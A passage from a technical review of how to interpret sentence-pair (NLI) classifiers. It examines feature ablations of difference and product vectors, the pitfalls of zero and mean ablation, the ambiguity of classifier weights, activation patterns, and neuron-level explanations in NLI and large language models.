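Reimers and Gurevych trained Sentence-BERT on SNLI and MultiNLI with seven combinations of features, using ten random seeds for each. They evaluated the models without the head on the development set of the STS benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. The scores are rank correlations, multiplied by 100, between the cosine similarity of u and v and the human ratings.

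In *BURT*, Li and Zhao (2020) ran the same comparison on a similar encoder that they had also trained on paraphrases of words and phrases. They tested it on five older similarity datasets without further training, and on the STS benchmark after training it on that benchmark's ratings. Both models use the absolute difference.

| Features during training | Sentence-BERT, STS benchmark (development set) | BURT, STS 2012–2016 | BURT, STS benchmark (test set, further training) |
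|---|---|---|---|
| u and v | 66.04 | 38.2 | 77.6 |
| difference | 69.78 | 56.6 | 84.2 |
| product | 70.54 | 67.1 | 81.7 |
| difference and product | 78.37 | 70.7 | 83.4 |
| u, v and product | 77.44 | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| u, v and difference | 80.78 | 73.7 | 84.3 |
| u, v, difference and product | 80.44 | 71.9 | 84.0 |

These scores evaluate the encoder trained with each head, not NLI accuracy. The score for u and v is probably low because the head scores each text separately and adds the results, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to place similar texts close together. Adding |u−v| or u∗v to the head's input creates that pressure.

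Reimers and Gurevych concluded that |u−v| matters most. This holds when u and v are also present, but the product alone did slightly better than |u−v| alone. In BURT, the product alone scored 10.5 points higher than the difference alone on the older datasets but 2.5 points lower on the STS benchmark. Further training shrank the gap between the best and worst combinations from 35.5 points to 6.7. A feature's importance therefore depends on which other features the head receives, how the encoder is trained afterwards, and what the test measures.

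Zhang and Li (2024), in *Advancing Semantic Textual Similarity Modeling*, trained encoders with a head that outputs a single number, where 0 stands for contradiction, 1 for neutral and 2 for entailment. With BERT, the average correlation on seven similarity tests was 53.30 for u and v alone, 54.84 for |u−v| alone, and 76.03 for all three. With RoBERTa, the figures were 60.99, 59.10 and 76.04. Removing either part lowers BERT's average by more than 20 points, so the 76 points can't sensibly be divided between them. The head also treats contradiction as the low end of a similarity scale, so even a large benefit from |u−v| could reflect similarity alone.

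Zhang and Li also fine-tuned two newer encoders, Jina Embeddings v2 and Nomic Embed, using the full set of features, and their average correlations rose by 1.6 and 1.3 points. But this training also added human similarity ratings, and Zhang and Li did not remove any features from these models, so the gains cannot be credited to |u−v|.

### Which label suffered?

The ablations of the tree-based model and ESIM give only overall accuracy. ESIM's accuracy fell by one point, a net loss of about 98 correct answers among 9,824 test pairs. Accuracy on contradictions would have fallen by about three points if all the lost answers were contradictions, but may not have changed if the removed features mainly helped to separate neutral pairs from entailments.

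An overall score can even move in the opposite direction from the result of interest. *Hyperbolic sentence representations for solving Textual Entailment* (2024) reports an ablation on a two-label version of SICK. The model places its vectors in a curved space and uses a version of the difference suited to that space. With u and v alone, accuracy was 71.1% and F1 was 24.0%. Adding the difference raised accuracy slightly, to 71.9%, but lowered F1 to 9.1% because the classifier became much worse at identifying the positive label.

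The same experiment shows that a feature may contain useful information even when it doesn't improve the classifier's performance. When the model also received the distance between u and v, accuracy rose to 82.4% and F1 to 65.8%. In this space, the distance depends only on the length of the difference vector, so the classifier already had the information but had not learned to extract it.

Reporting each label separately is easy. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) does this in an ablation of hand-designed features on SICK. The full model's accuracy was 82.8%, with F1 scores of 78.3% for entailment, 81.2% for contradiction and 85.4% for neutral. Such a breakdown at least shows whether removing a feature affects contradictions more than other pairs.

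### Why retraining and overwriting can disagree

A retrained classifier can compensate for a missing component, whereas an overwritten one keeps its old weights. Linear regression makes the contrast exact. Suppose a feature has weight β and takes the value xᵢ in example i, with mean x̄. One can overwrite the feature by shuffling its values among the examples. As *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) derives, this raises the total squared error by an average of

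2β² Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

If one instead removes the feature and refits the model, the error rises by

β² Σᵢ δᵢ²

where δᵢ is the part of xᵢ that a linear combination of the other features cannot predict. For an entry of u−v, δᵢ is always zero when u and v are present. Refitting therefore costs nothing, but if the entry has a weight of 0.5 and a variance of 1, shuffling it raises the mean squared error by 0.5. The first result shows that the feature is replaceable, and the second that this particular model gives it weight.

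The result of overwriting depends on the replacement values, and for comparison features every choice has a problem. Overwriting is therefore not clearly the better test of what a trained classifier relies on.

### Overwriting creates impossible inputs

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the common replacements for a removed component's value. Zero ablation sets the component to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input. The paper points out that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Zero is an even worse choice for |u−v|, because a difference of zero means that the two vectors are identical.

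In the earlier example, u = (0.9, 0.2) and v = (0.8, −0.7), so |u−v| is (0.1, 0.9) and u∗v is (0.72, −0.14). Setting the |u−v| block to zero gives the head an input that no pair of texts could produce. A zero difference means that the two vectors are identical, but the u and v blocks still contain different vectors. The product block also conflicts with a zero difference, because identical vectors would make each of its entries a square, and −0.14 is negative.

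Replacing the difference vector with its mean or with one from another pair does not solve the problem. If the mean is (0.4, 0.4), the head may receive it alongside a u and v whose actual difference is (0.1, 0.9). A difference vector from another pair will almost always conflict with u and v too.

Statisticians know this problem from correlated features. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, argue that shuffling a feature without restriction gives flawed importance scores because the model has to extrapolate to combinations unlike its data. One remedy is to draw replacements only from values that are realistic given the other features, though *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that this changes the question being answered. The remedy fails for |u−v| because u and v determine its value,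 so the only realistic replacement is the original value and the measured importance is always zero.

The damage from an inconsistent input depends on the head. In a single-layer head, each block contributes separately to the scores, so replacing |u−v| with a constant removes that block's variation and shifts each label's score by a fixed amount. Zero and mean ablation differ only in the size of these shifts.

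Even so, the remaining weights may not work well alone, because training adjusted them to work with the missing block. Suppose one dimension has weights of −1 for u, 1 for v and 2 for the signed difference. The total is

−u + v + 2(u−v) = u − v

Setting the difference block to zero leaves v − u, which reverses the comparison. A classifier retrained without that block could learn u − v from the other two blocks.

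In a head with a nonlinear hidden layer, an inconsistent input can also produce hidden values that never occurred in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the misleading effect of the replacement value "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, which had to complete sentences with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as resampled values. Spoofing therefore caused most of the damage measured with the usual methods.

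Optimal ablation is simple for a single-layer head. Replacing the block with a constant only shifts each label's score by a fixed amount, so one can leave out the block and refit one bias per label.

### Zero ablation can single out contradictions

Reporting results by label does not make zero ablation safe. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place replacement values on a scale. The component's original value is at +1, its value on a matched input with the opposite label is at −1, and the midpoint is at 0. For a component with original value a, opposite value b and midpoint m, the position of a replacement value x is

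λ = 2(m − x) / (b − a)

Suppose an entry of |u−v| is typically 0.9 for contradictions and 0.3 for entailments, so the midpoint is 0.6. Replacing the entry with zero gives λ = −2 for a contradiction, which is well past the typical value for an entailment. It gives λ = +2 for an entailment, which moves the entry further from the typical value for a contradiction. The classifier will therefore tend to misclassify contradictions and still classify entailments correctly, even if the entry only measures word overlap. Replacing the entry with 0.6 would treat the two labels alike.

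Whether zero and mean ablation agree depends on the component's average. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on language models that had to prefer grammatical sentences. In five models with average activations close to zero, the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages often differed clearly from zero, the correlation was 0.541. The entries of |u−v| are never negative, so their averages are above zero unless the two texts always have the same value. The choice of replacement is therefore likely to matter for this block.

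### Hidden backups and collateral damage

A component can also look unimportant because other parts of the network make up for its loss without retraining. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". When they removed the three attention heads that mainly supply the name, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 0.28 from a margin of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

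Ahmad and colleagues argue that such backups are often active before anything is removed. They used true and false statements to test 81 neurons and other directions downstream of the main signal in four language models. Of the 68 that responded reliably to changes in the signal, 52 worked against it. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like a repair. Similarly, in the example above with weights of −1, 1 and 2, the u and v blocks partly cancel the difference block.

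In a single-layer head, overwriting one block cannot change the contributions of the others. In ESIM it can, because a recurrent network processes the differences and products together with the original word vectors.

Overwriting can also exaggerate a component's importance. In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) studied networks that label positions in genetic sequences, and removed the layers that let each position draw on a wider stretch of the sequence. On simulated data, removing these layers from a trained network lowered accuracy 8.3 times as much as training a network without them. On real human genomes, the ratio was 16.1. The removed layers included normalisation steps that also carried information about the whole sequence, so the ablation destroyed a second source of information. When the network normalised each position separately, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

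These studies did not examine difference or product vectors, so the size of the effects may differ for those. But they show that a loss in performance has no obvious interpretation, whether it is small or large.

### Comparing with a random removal

Any large enough disturbance can damage a network, so the drop in performance after removing a component needs to be compared with a baseline. In the study of grammatical agreement, mean ablation of the units that responded most to a grammatical contrast lowered performance by 7.88%, not much more than the 5.82% drop from mean ablation of random units.

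Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, use a more closely matched control. They replace a block's output with its mean and record the change in each dimension. Then they apply the same changes to the original output in shuffled order, so the disturbance has the same size and location but no longer matches what the block computed. In the smallest version of MambaVision, an image classifier, the real ablations lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average. The average difference between the real and shuffled accuracy losses was close to zero, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016 points. In another image classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, so the method can detect a block whose content matters.

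A second useful control is to remove a component that should affect a different task. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) removed the parts of sentence vectors associated with either syntax or meaning. Removing the syntactic part hurt a classifier of grammatical templates much more than removing the semantic part did, and the reverse was true for finding paraphrases. Removing permuted versions of either part had minimal effect. These results are better evidence than a general loss of accuracy because they connect each part to a particular ability.

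Retraining needs a baseline too, since removing a block changes the size of the classifier head. In *LLM Features Can Hurt GNNs* (2026), adding 384 numbers from a sentence encoder to a classifier's input lowered accuracy by 17 points, averaged over ten seeds. Adding 768 numbers from another encoder lowered it by almost 20 points. The number of inputs can therefore affect accuracy apart from their content, though the effect should be much smaller on SNLI because this classifier had only 60 training examples.

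### An ablation that would test the claim

To test the claim that |u−v| helps a bi-encoder detect contradiction, one would train the full model on [u; v; |u−v|; u∗v], a version without |u−v|, one without u∗v, and one without either. The features are removed both separately and together because each may compensate for the other's absence. Kousar and Zia found that removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the single removals.

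Another version would replace |u−v| with |u−v′|, where v′ is the vector of a hypothesis from another pair chosen at random. This block has the same number of entries and a similar range of values, but it does not compare the two texts in the pair. If it restores the lost accuracy, the loss probably came from the size of the head or some other side effect of removing the original block.

Each version needs to be trained with several random seeds. If accuracy on contradictions varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference in mean accuracy between two versions has a standard error of about 0.65 points with three runs each and 0.36 with ten. A one-point effect would be hard to establish with three runs each.

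The training data must also be hard to fit without learning the relation. InferSent, for example, was close to chance on many comparison sentences until such sentences were added to its training data, so removing |u−v| before that could hardly have lowered its accuracy on them. The training set should therefore include pairs in which negation, antonyms and word overlap do not predict the label, and the test set should use different words and sentence patterns.

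The main result would be the selective loss:

selective loss = loss on contradictions − average loss on the other two labels

If removing |u−v| lowers accuracy from 85% to 80% on contradictions and from 86% to 85% on each of the other labels, the selective loss is 4 points (5 minus 1). Researchers should also report F1 for each label, because a classifier that simply predicts "contradiction" less often will get fewer contradictions right. They should also break down the losses by type of contradiction, such as antonyms, negation, numbers and swapped roles.

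| Result of retraining without the absolute difference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All labels lose accuracy, and the random block restores it | The head needed more inputs or weights |
| Contradictions suffer on ordinary SNLI pairs but not on balanced pairs | The block helped with a shortcut |
| Only contradictions based on antonyms suffer | The block helped to compare particular word meanings |
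| All types of contradiction suffer on balanced pairs, more than the other labels, and the random block does not help | The block helped to detect contradiction |
| No label suffers | The block was unnecessary, or the new classifier compensated |

In the last case, one can return to the full classifier, replace |u−v| with its mean and refit the constant for each label. The baseline shuffles the dimensions of that change and also refits the constants. If the classifier misses many more contradictions on balanced pairs with the unshuffled change than with the shuffled one, it depended on the content of |u−v| for those pairs, even though a new classifier can work without it.

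## Can weights and neurons be read as relations?

An ablation shows what happens without a component. One can also inspect the weights that the classification head gives to each feature, or the activity of single neurons in the head's hidden layers. The head has a separate block of weights for difference vectors, so these weights can be examined on their own. For the signed difference u−v, however, large weights for the contradiction label do not show that the classifier detects contradiction from the difference, because the same classifier can be written with large, small or zero weights in that block.

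### The same classifier with different weights

Take a linear head on [u; v; u−v] whose three blocks have the weights A, B and C. Its scores are

Au + Bv + C(u−v) = (A+C)u + (B−C)v

The scores depend only on A+C and B−C. Replacing (A, B, C) with (A−T, B+T, C+T) changes neither, for any T, because T cancels in both, so every score stays the same.

With one number per text, three versions of a head look like this:

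| Weight on u | Weight on v | Weight on u−v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 2u − v |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | u + (u−v) = 2u − v |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | v + 2(u−v) = 2u − v |

For any pair of texts, the heads in the top and bottom rows give the same scores, so they are the same classifier. Yet someone reading only the weights would conclude that the top head ignores the difference and the bottom one relies on it heavily.

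Overwriting u−v with zero would nonetheless change the bottom head's scores and leave the top head's alone.

### What training does to the difference block

Training often includes an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Heads with the same scores make the same errors, so the penalty alone decides between them. For one entry of each block, the penalty after a shift of T is proportional to

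(A−T)² + (B+T)² + (C+T)²

If (A, B, C) are already the best weights, this expression must be smallest at T = 0, so its derivative there must be zero:

−2A + 2B + 2C = 0, and therefore C = A − B

In the example, the penalty selects (1, 0, 1) because its squares add up to 2, while those of the other two versions each add up to 5. A and B determine C, so the difference block adds no information to the other two. The result also holds for the first layer of a deeper head, because the shift leaves the input to every hidden unit unchanged. Mou and colleagues penalised squared weights and used the signed difference, so the difference block of their tree-based model should be close to A−B.

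The block can have sizeable weights even in a classifier whose score doesn't depend on the premise. Suppose the score is v, as it would be for a classifier that only detects whether the hypothesis mentions sleep. The weights that produce this score with the smallest sum of squares are 1/3 for u, 2/3 for v and −1/3 for u−v.

An L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values instead of squares, can give a different picture of the same classifier:

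| Score | Weights (A, B, C) with an L2 penalty | Weights (A, B, C) with an L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2u − v | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| u − v | (1/3, −1/3, 2/3) | (0, 0, 1) |
| v | (1/3, 2/3, −1/3) | (0, 1, 0) |

The L1 weights are easier to read here because they put all the weight on u−v for a pure comparison and none on it for the score that ignores the premise. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes the same effect in linear classifiers trained on a network's neurons. The penalty affects the weights and therefore how the neurons are ranked. L1 tends to select a few specialised neurons, while L2 favours groups.

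Training without a penalty does not make the block more informative. Because plain gradient descent changes the three blocks in proportion to u, v and u−v, the change in C is always the change in A minus the change in B, and C − (A−B) keeps its starting value. If the weights start at random values, whatever the difference block contains beyond A−B is left over from the random start. (Optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately, break this exact rule, but the choice between equivalent weights then depends on the optimiser.)

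### Absolute differences, products and hidden layers

The absolute difference is easier to interpret in this respect. In one dimension, a score of au + bv + c|u−v| rises with u at a rate of a+c when u is larger than v and a−c when it is smaller. The rate changes by 2c at u = v, so the scores determine c. Similarly, if the score contains d·uv, then d is the amount by which the effect of u grows when v increases by 1. Heads with different weights on |u−v| or u∗v therefore give different scores on at least some vectors.

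The size of such a weight still isn't meaningful by itself, because the label probabilities depend only on the gaps between label scores. Adding the same number to an entry's weight for all three labels doesn't change the probabilities. A weight of 0.5 for contradiction therefore can't be interpreted without the weights for entailment and neutral.

The weights also depend on the scale of the encoder's vectors. If every entry of u and v doubles, the head can give the same scores by halving its weights on u, v and |u−v| and dividing those on u∗v by four. The sizes of the weights therefore do not show whether the difference or the product matters more. The spread of each block's contributions to the scores is a better measure of importance.

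Redundancy can also return if the vectors take only a limited range of values. Suppose an entry is always close to 0 or 1, depending on whether the text mentions some topic. For values of exactly 0 and 1,

|u−v| = u + v − 2uv

and a head with all four blocks can again shift weight between them. A head that gives |u−v| a weight of 1 and ignores everything else then has the same scores as one that ignores |u−v| and gives u, v and u∗v the weights 1, 1 and −2.

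Hidden layers make individual weights even harder to interpret. InferSent's hidden layer is linear, so its units can be mixed in any reversible way and the next layer can undo the mixing without changing the output. Only the product of the two weight matrices has a fixed meaning. With a nonlinear hidden layer, averages over the weights can be misleading. For example, two hidden units can turn u−v into |u−v| by giving u−v weights of 1 and −1. The average weight is then zero, although the head depends entirely on the size of the difference.

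### Weights that cancel noise

Even when the weights are unique, a large weight does not mean that the input carries the signal. Haufe and colleagues made this point in 2014 about brain recordings, where researchers train linear classifiers on many correlated measurements. Take two inputs,

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The weights (1, −1) recover the signal perfectly, since x₁ − x₂ = signal. The two weights are equal in magnitude, but x₂ contains no signal and only helps remove the noise from x₁.

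The same thing could happen in a text-pair classifier. One entry of |u−v| might grow with both contradiction and caption length, while another grows only with length. The head would give the second entry a negative weight for contradiction, and a reader of the weights might think that this entry detects agreement between the texts.

In neuroscience, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that decoders give weight to brain areas without a relevant signal because this cancels correlated noise. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* warns that biological interpretations of a classifier's raw weights can be "severely misleading". It describes such classifiers as backward models, which compute the variable of interest from the measurements. A forward model describes how the underlying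 factors produce the measurements, and its coefficients are easier to interpret.

Haufe and colleagues' correction turns a backward model into a forward one. Let ŝ = w·x be the classifier's score, and write each input as a multiple of the score plus a remainder,

x = aŝ + ε

The vector a is the activation pattern, which shows how much each input changes when the score rises by 1. If the remainder ε is uncorrelated with the score, the covariance between x and ŝ is a times the variance of ŝ. Since ŝ = w·x, that covariance is also Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Hence

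a = Σₓw / var(ŝ)

*Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* gives the general formula for several scores as ΣₓWΣŝ⁻¹, where W has one column of weights for each score and Σŝ⁻¹ is the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix.

Suppose the signal has a variance of 1 and the independent noise a variance of 4. Then x₁ has a variance of 5, x₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The first entry of Σₓw is 5 − 4 = 1 and the second is 4 − 4 = 0, so the corrected pattern is (1, 0), which correctly gives x₂ a value of zero.

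The derivation assumes that the inputs depend linearly on the scores and that the remainder is uncorrelated with them. If an input depends nonlinearly on the score, the pattern captures only the linear part. The general formula also uses an inverse that does not exist when the scores are redundant. This happens in NLI heads with an L2 penalty, because the penalty makes an entry's weights for the three labels sum to zero. The three scores then have a constant sum, so any one of them follows from the other two. Analysing a single contrast, such as the contradiction score minus the entailment score, avoids this problem.

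Activation patterns also solve the problem of equivalent weights, because weights that produce the same score have the same pattern. If u and v are independent and each have a variance of 1, all three versions of the 2u−v head have the pattern 0.4 for u, −0.2 for v and 0.6 for u−v.

However, a pattern does not show what the classifier uses. For a classifier whose score is v, the pattern is 0 for u, 1 for v and −1 for u−v. The value for u−v is as large in magnitude as the value for v, although the classifier ignores the premise, because u−v contains v and so varies with the score. The pattern shows which inputs correlate with a decision and the weights show how the head combines the inputs, but neither is enough to establish that a block encodes contradiction.

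### When the weights had names

Reading weights worked well in one study of word pairs. Roller and Erk trained a logistic regression on the concatenated vectors of a possible hypernym and a second word. Half of the classifier's weights apply to the possible hypernym, and they form a vector of 300 entries, the same length as a word vector. The entries are unlabeled, but Roller and Erk found a way to interpret them.

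They had built the word vectors from a table M of how often each word occurs in each grammatical context. An example of a context is being the word before "such as cats". They compressed this table by factorising it,

M ≈ WCᵀ

where each row of W is a word vector and each row of C is a context vector. Words and contexts therefore share the same 300 dimensions. Roller and Erk could take the classifier's weights for the hypernym and look for the words and contexts that pointed in the most similar direction.

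If the classifier had memorised the hypernyms in its training data, those words should have been closest to the weights. But few of the closest words were in the data. In the medical dataset, the closest words included "unlockable" and "team-up", which have nothing to do with medicine.

The contexts were far more informative. On BLESS, the six closest contexts were all "such as" followed by a noun, including "submarine", "ship" and "seal". On the medical dataset, all six used "such as" or "including". Roller and Erk report that similar contexts made up most of the next 30 to 50. The classifier learned this kind of phrase, which linguists had used to identify hypernyms for more than two decades, from word vectors and labels alone. Levy and colleagues' classifiers had shown only weak signs of it. Roller and Erk attribute this to the earlier work's sparse vectors and to its contexts, which did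 not join "such as" to the noun after it.

The result was less clear on two other datasets. In one, the same words appeared in both true and false pairs, so a word's suitability as a hypernym was less useful for predicting the label. The other mixed many relations, including the one between an instrument and its purpose. When Roller and Erk retrained the classifier with only hypernyms as positive examples, "such as" moved to the top of the ranking, along with some odd phrases like "retailer of", because the data contained many consumer goods.

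They also used the weights to build a new classifier. They removed the direction of the weights from every word vector, trained another classifier on what remained, and repeated this to find more features. The resulting model also used word similarity and a measure of whether one word's contexts include the other's, and it matched or outperformed earlier models on several datasets.

This is good evidence about what the weights contain, because the translation into contexts did not depend on the classifier and could have produced a meaningless list. But the evidence concerns only one word at a time, and the method needs a set of named vectors in the same space. InferSent's u and v are produced by a recurrent network, and there is no matching table of contexts for interpreting their entries.

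### Neurons in an NLI classifier

If the weights have no names, one can look instead at when a neuron is active. Mu and Andreas (2020) did this in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* for an NLI classifier they trained on SNLI. Its recurrent encoder turns the two texts into vectors u and v of 512 numbers each. The head receives u, v, their product and their difference (the paper does not mention an absolute value), which makes 2,048 numbers. It has two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and a final layer that computes the label probabilities.

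Mu and Andreas studied the second hidden layer, whose neurons feed directly into the label scores. They counted a neuron as firing whenever its output, which is never negative, was above zero. They recorded which of 10,000 validation pairs made each neuron fire, and left out neurons that fired on fewer than 500 of them. Many neurons in the model never fired.

To describe a neuron, they searched for a logical formula that is true of the pairs on which it fires. The building blocks were simple facts about a pair:

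- whether the premise or the hypothesis contains a given word, out of the 2,000 most common ones
- whether either contains a given part of speech
- whether the two texts share more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words

A formula could join these with AND, OR and NOT. Another operator, NEIGHBORS, replaced a word with the five words whose vectors were closest to its own, so one formula could cover "couch" and similar words.

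The measure of fit was intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of pairs on which the neuron fires and the formula is true, divided by the number on which at least one of these holds. If a neuron fires on 1,000 pairs, the formula is true of 800, and both hold for 300, the score is 300/1,500 = 0.2. The search first scores all the simple facts and keeps the ten best. It then extends each one with every possible addition, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

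The table describes six neurons, using formulas with at most five parts. The weights are those between the neuron and each label's score.

| Neuron | Formula, in words | IoU | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | "Nobody" in the hypothesis, with three exceptions | 0.465 | −0.117 | −0.053 | 0.047 |
| 15 | "Eating", "sitting", "sleeping" or "sits" in the hypothesis, and no "sits" in the premise | 0.239 | −0.083 | −0.059 | 0.086 |
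| 133 | A word like "couch", or "inside", "home", "indoors" or "eating", in the hypothesis | 0.202 | −0.125 | −0.024 | 0.088 |
| 870 | Mainly "man" in the premise but not in the hypothesis | 0.123 | −0.046 | −0.021 | 0.040 |
| 99 | Mainly a word overlap above 75% | 0.118 | 0.043 | −0.029 | −0.021 |
| 473 | A noun in the premise, and no "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody" in the hypothesis | 0.586 | 0.020 | 0.016 | −0.050 |

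Several of these formulas describe the annotation artifacts that hypothesis-only models rely on. Mu and Andreas conclude that individual neurons have learned the shallow cues that make NLI models fail on other data.

Because these neurons connect directly to the labels, their weights are unusually easy to interpret. For one pair, with the hypothesis that two men are sitting down, neuron 15 had an activation of about 28. Multiplying this by the difference between its contradiction and entailment weights (0.169) shows that the neuron raises the contradiction score by 4.7 relative to the entailment score. This multiplies the odds of contradiction over entailment by roughly 100. The neuron's own contribution is exact, although other neurons may counteract it.

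### How well do the formulas fit?

Neuron 15's IoU of 0.239 is low for a description of a neuron. If the neuron and its formula each cover the same number of pairs, the formula is true of only 39% of the pairs on which the neuron fires. For neuron 870, the figure would be 22%. Longer formulas raise the scores, which on this model were still rising beyond 30 parts. But a longer formula can always fit the pairs used in the search at least as well as a shorter one, so the rise does not show that the neurons follow complicated rules.

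A high IoU can also be uninformative, because a formula that is true of every pair has an IoU equal to the share of pairs on which the neuron fires. Neuron 473 has the highest score in the table, but Mu and Andreas list its meaning as unclear. Its formula is true of most pairs, so the score may mean little more than that the neuron fires more than half the time. When Mu and Andreas allowed only one fact per formula, the best match for 17 neurons was "the premise contains a singular noun", which is true of nearly every caption. An IoU should therefore be compared with the neuron's firing rate.

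The choice of building blocks also limited what the search could find. No block represents a contradiction between two texts, or even the presence of antonyms. Neuron 870's formula, which tests whether "man" appears in one text but not the other, is about as close to a comparison as these blocks allow. If a neuron did respond to contradiction in general, the search would have described it with a list of words common in contradictions. The results show that some neurons follow shortcuts fairly closely, but they don't rule out neurons that follow the relation.

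Adding the correct label as a building block would partly solve the problem, but a neuron that follows many shortcuts would also match the label. A stricter test would be to run balanced sets of pairs, like the four about the shop, through the network and calculate the relation effect and the negation effect from each neuron's activations.

Even a neuron that clearly tracks a relation would provide little evidence about the difference vector. The second hidden layer receives the output of the first, which has already mixed u, v, the product and the difference. Mu and Andreas's method does not show which of these four inputs made a neuron fire.

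### Neurons, accuracy and edited pairs

Mu and Andreas next asked whether neurons with better explanations help the model. For each neuron, they measured the model's accuracy on the inputs that activated it. In an image classifier, accuracy rose with IoU (correlation 0.31), but in the NLI model, using formulas with up to three parts, it fell (correlation −0.60). They argue that a few words cannot capture the reasoning that NLI requires, so a neuron that fits a short formula well is probably following a spurious cue.

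That explanation is plausible, but the finding does not fit easily with other evidence. Shortcuts usually make ordinary SNLI pairs easier, and ESIM did much better on pairs that a simple model could label from the hypothesis alone. So a neuron that fires for "sleeping" should mostly fire on pairs that the classifier gets right. The correlation may partly reflect other factors, such as how many of the pairs are neutral or how often each neuron fires. Comparing accuracy within each label and among neurons with similar firing rates would help settle this.

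They also used the formulas to edit pairs by hand so that the model would get them wrong:

| Target | Edit | Correct label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 39 | "The ladies are cooking" becomes "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
| Neuron 133 | "5 women sit around a table" gains "near a couch" | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
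| Neuron 15 | The premise loses a phrase about reaching into a golf hole; the hypothesis says that the woman is sitting down | contradiction → neutral | stays contradiction |
| Neuron 941, which fires for words like "inside" | The people in the premise sit in a pool instead of a station; the hypothesis says that they are inside | entailment → neutral | stays entailment |

The first two edits add the word the neuron responds to, and the predicted label changes in the expected direction. The other two change the premise but leave the cue in the hypothesis, and the predicted label stays the same. These edits are more convincing evidence than a list of matching sentences, because each formula led to a prediction about new inputs. But Mu and Andreas chose these four examples and give no success rate for such edits.

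The edits also do not isolate the neurons. Adding "nobody" changes the hypothesis vector, and with it the activations of many neurons besides 39. To test neuron 39 alone, one would have to hold it at its old value after the edit and check whether the label still changes. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof that a model encodes a concept, and add that a missing explanation does not prove the concept is absent. Sajjad and colleagues also class the method as non-causal, and note that methods of this kind cannot find groups of neurons that represent a concept together.

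### A neuron's meaning can depend on the dataset

Mu and Andreas described their neurons using only SNLI. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed why this is risky in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Individual BERT neurons appeared to encode a single, simple concept in one dataset, but the same neurons showed different patterns in another. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts that emerged from different datasets as entirely unrelated.

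Suppose a neuron adds up two properties of a text, how much it is about sport and how many dates it contains. In a collection of photo captions, which seldom contain dates, the strongest activations all come from sport, while in a collection of historical articles they come from dates. The neuron would seem to have a clear meaning in either dataset, but a description based on only one of them would be incomplete.

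Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish directions that represent a concept throughout the model's space from those that do so only within one dataset, and they recommend testing on several datasets. For NLI, one could describe a neuron using SNLI's captions and then test the description on MultiNLI's telephone conversations and government documents. A neuron that fires for "sitting" in SNLI may respond to something different in MultiNLI. The description would then still help explain the classifier's errors on SNLI, but it would not support a claim about contradiction in general.

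### Do most neurons have one job?

In late 2026, several studies found that neurons in large language models are much easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. In October, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and says the share depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing.

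A month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported detailed tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most neurons had either one kind of role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a model given a description could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons still had several unrelated meanings.

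*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes the name "John" for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This measure differs from Cammarata's because a neuron could still contribute different concepts at different times.

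Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described with as few neurons as features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers use to extract features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

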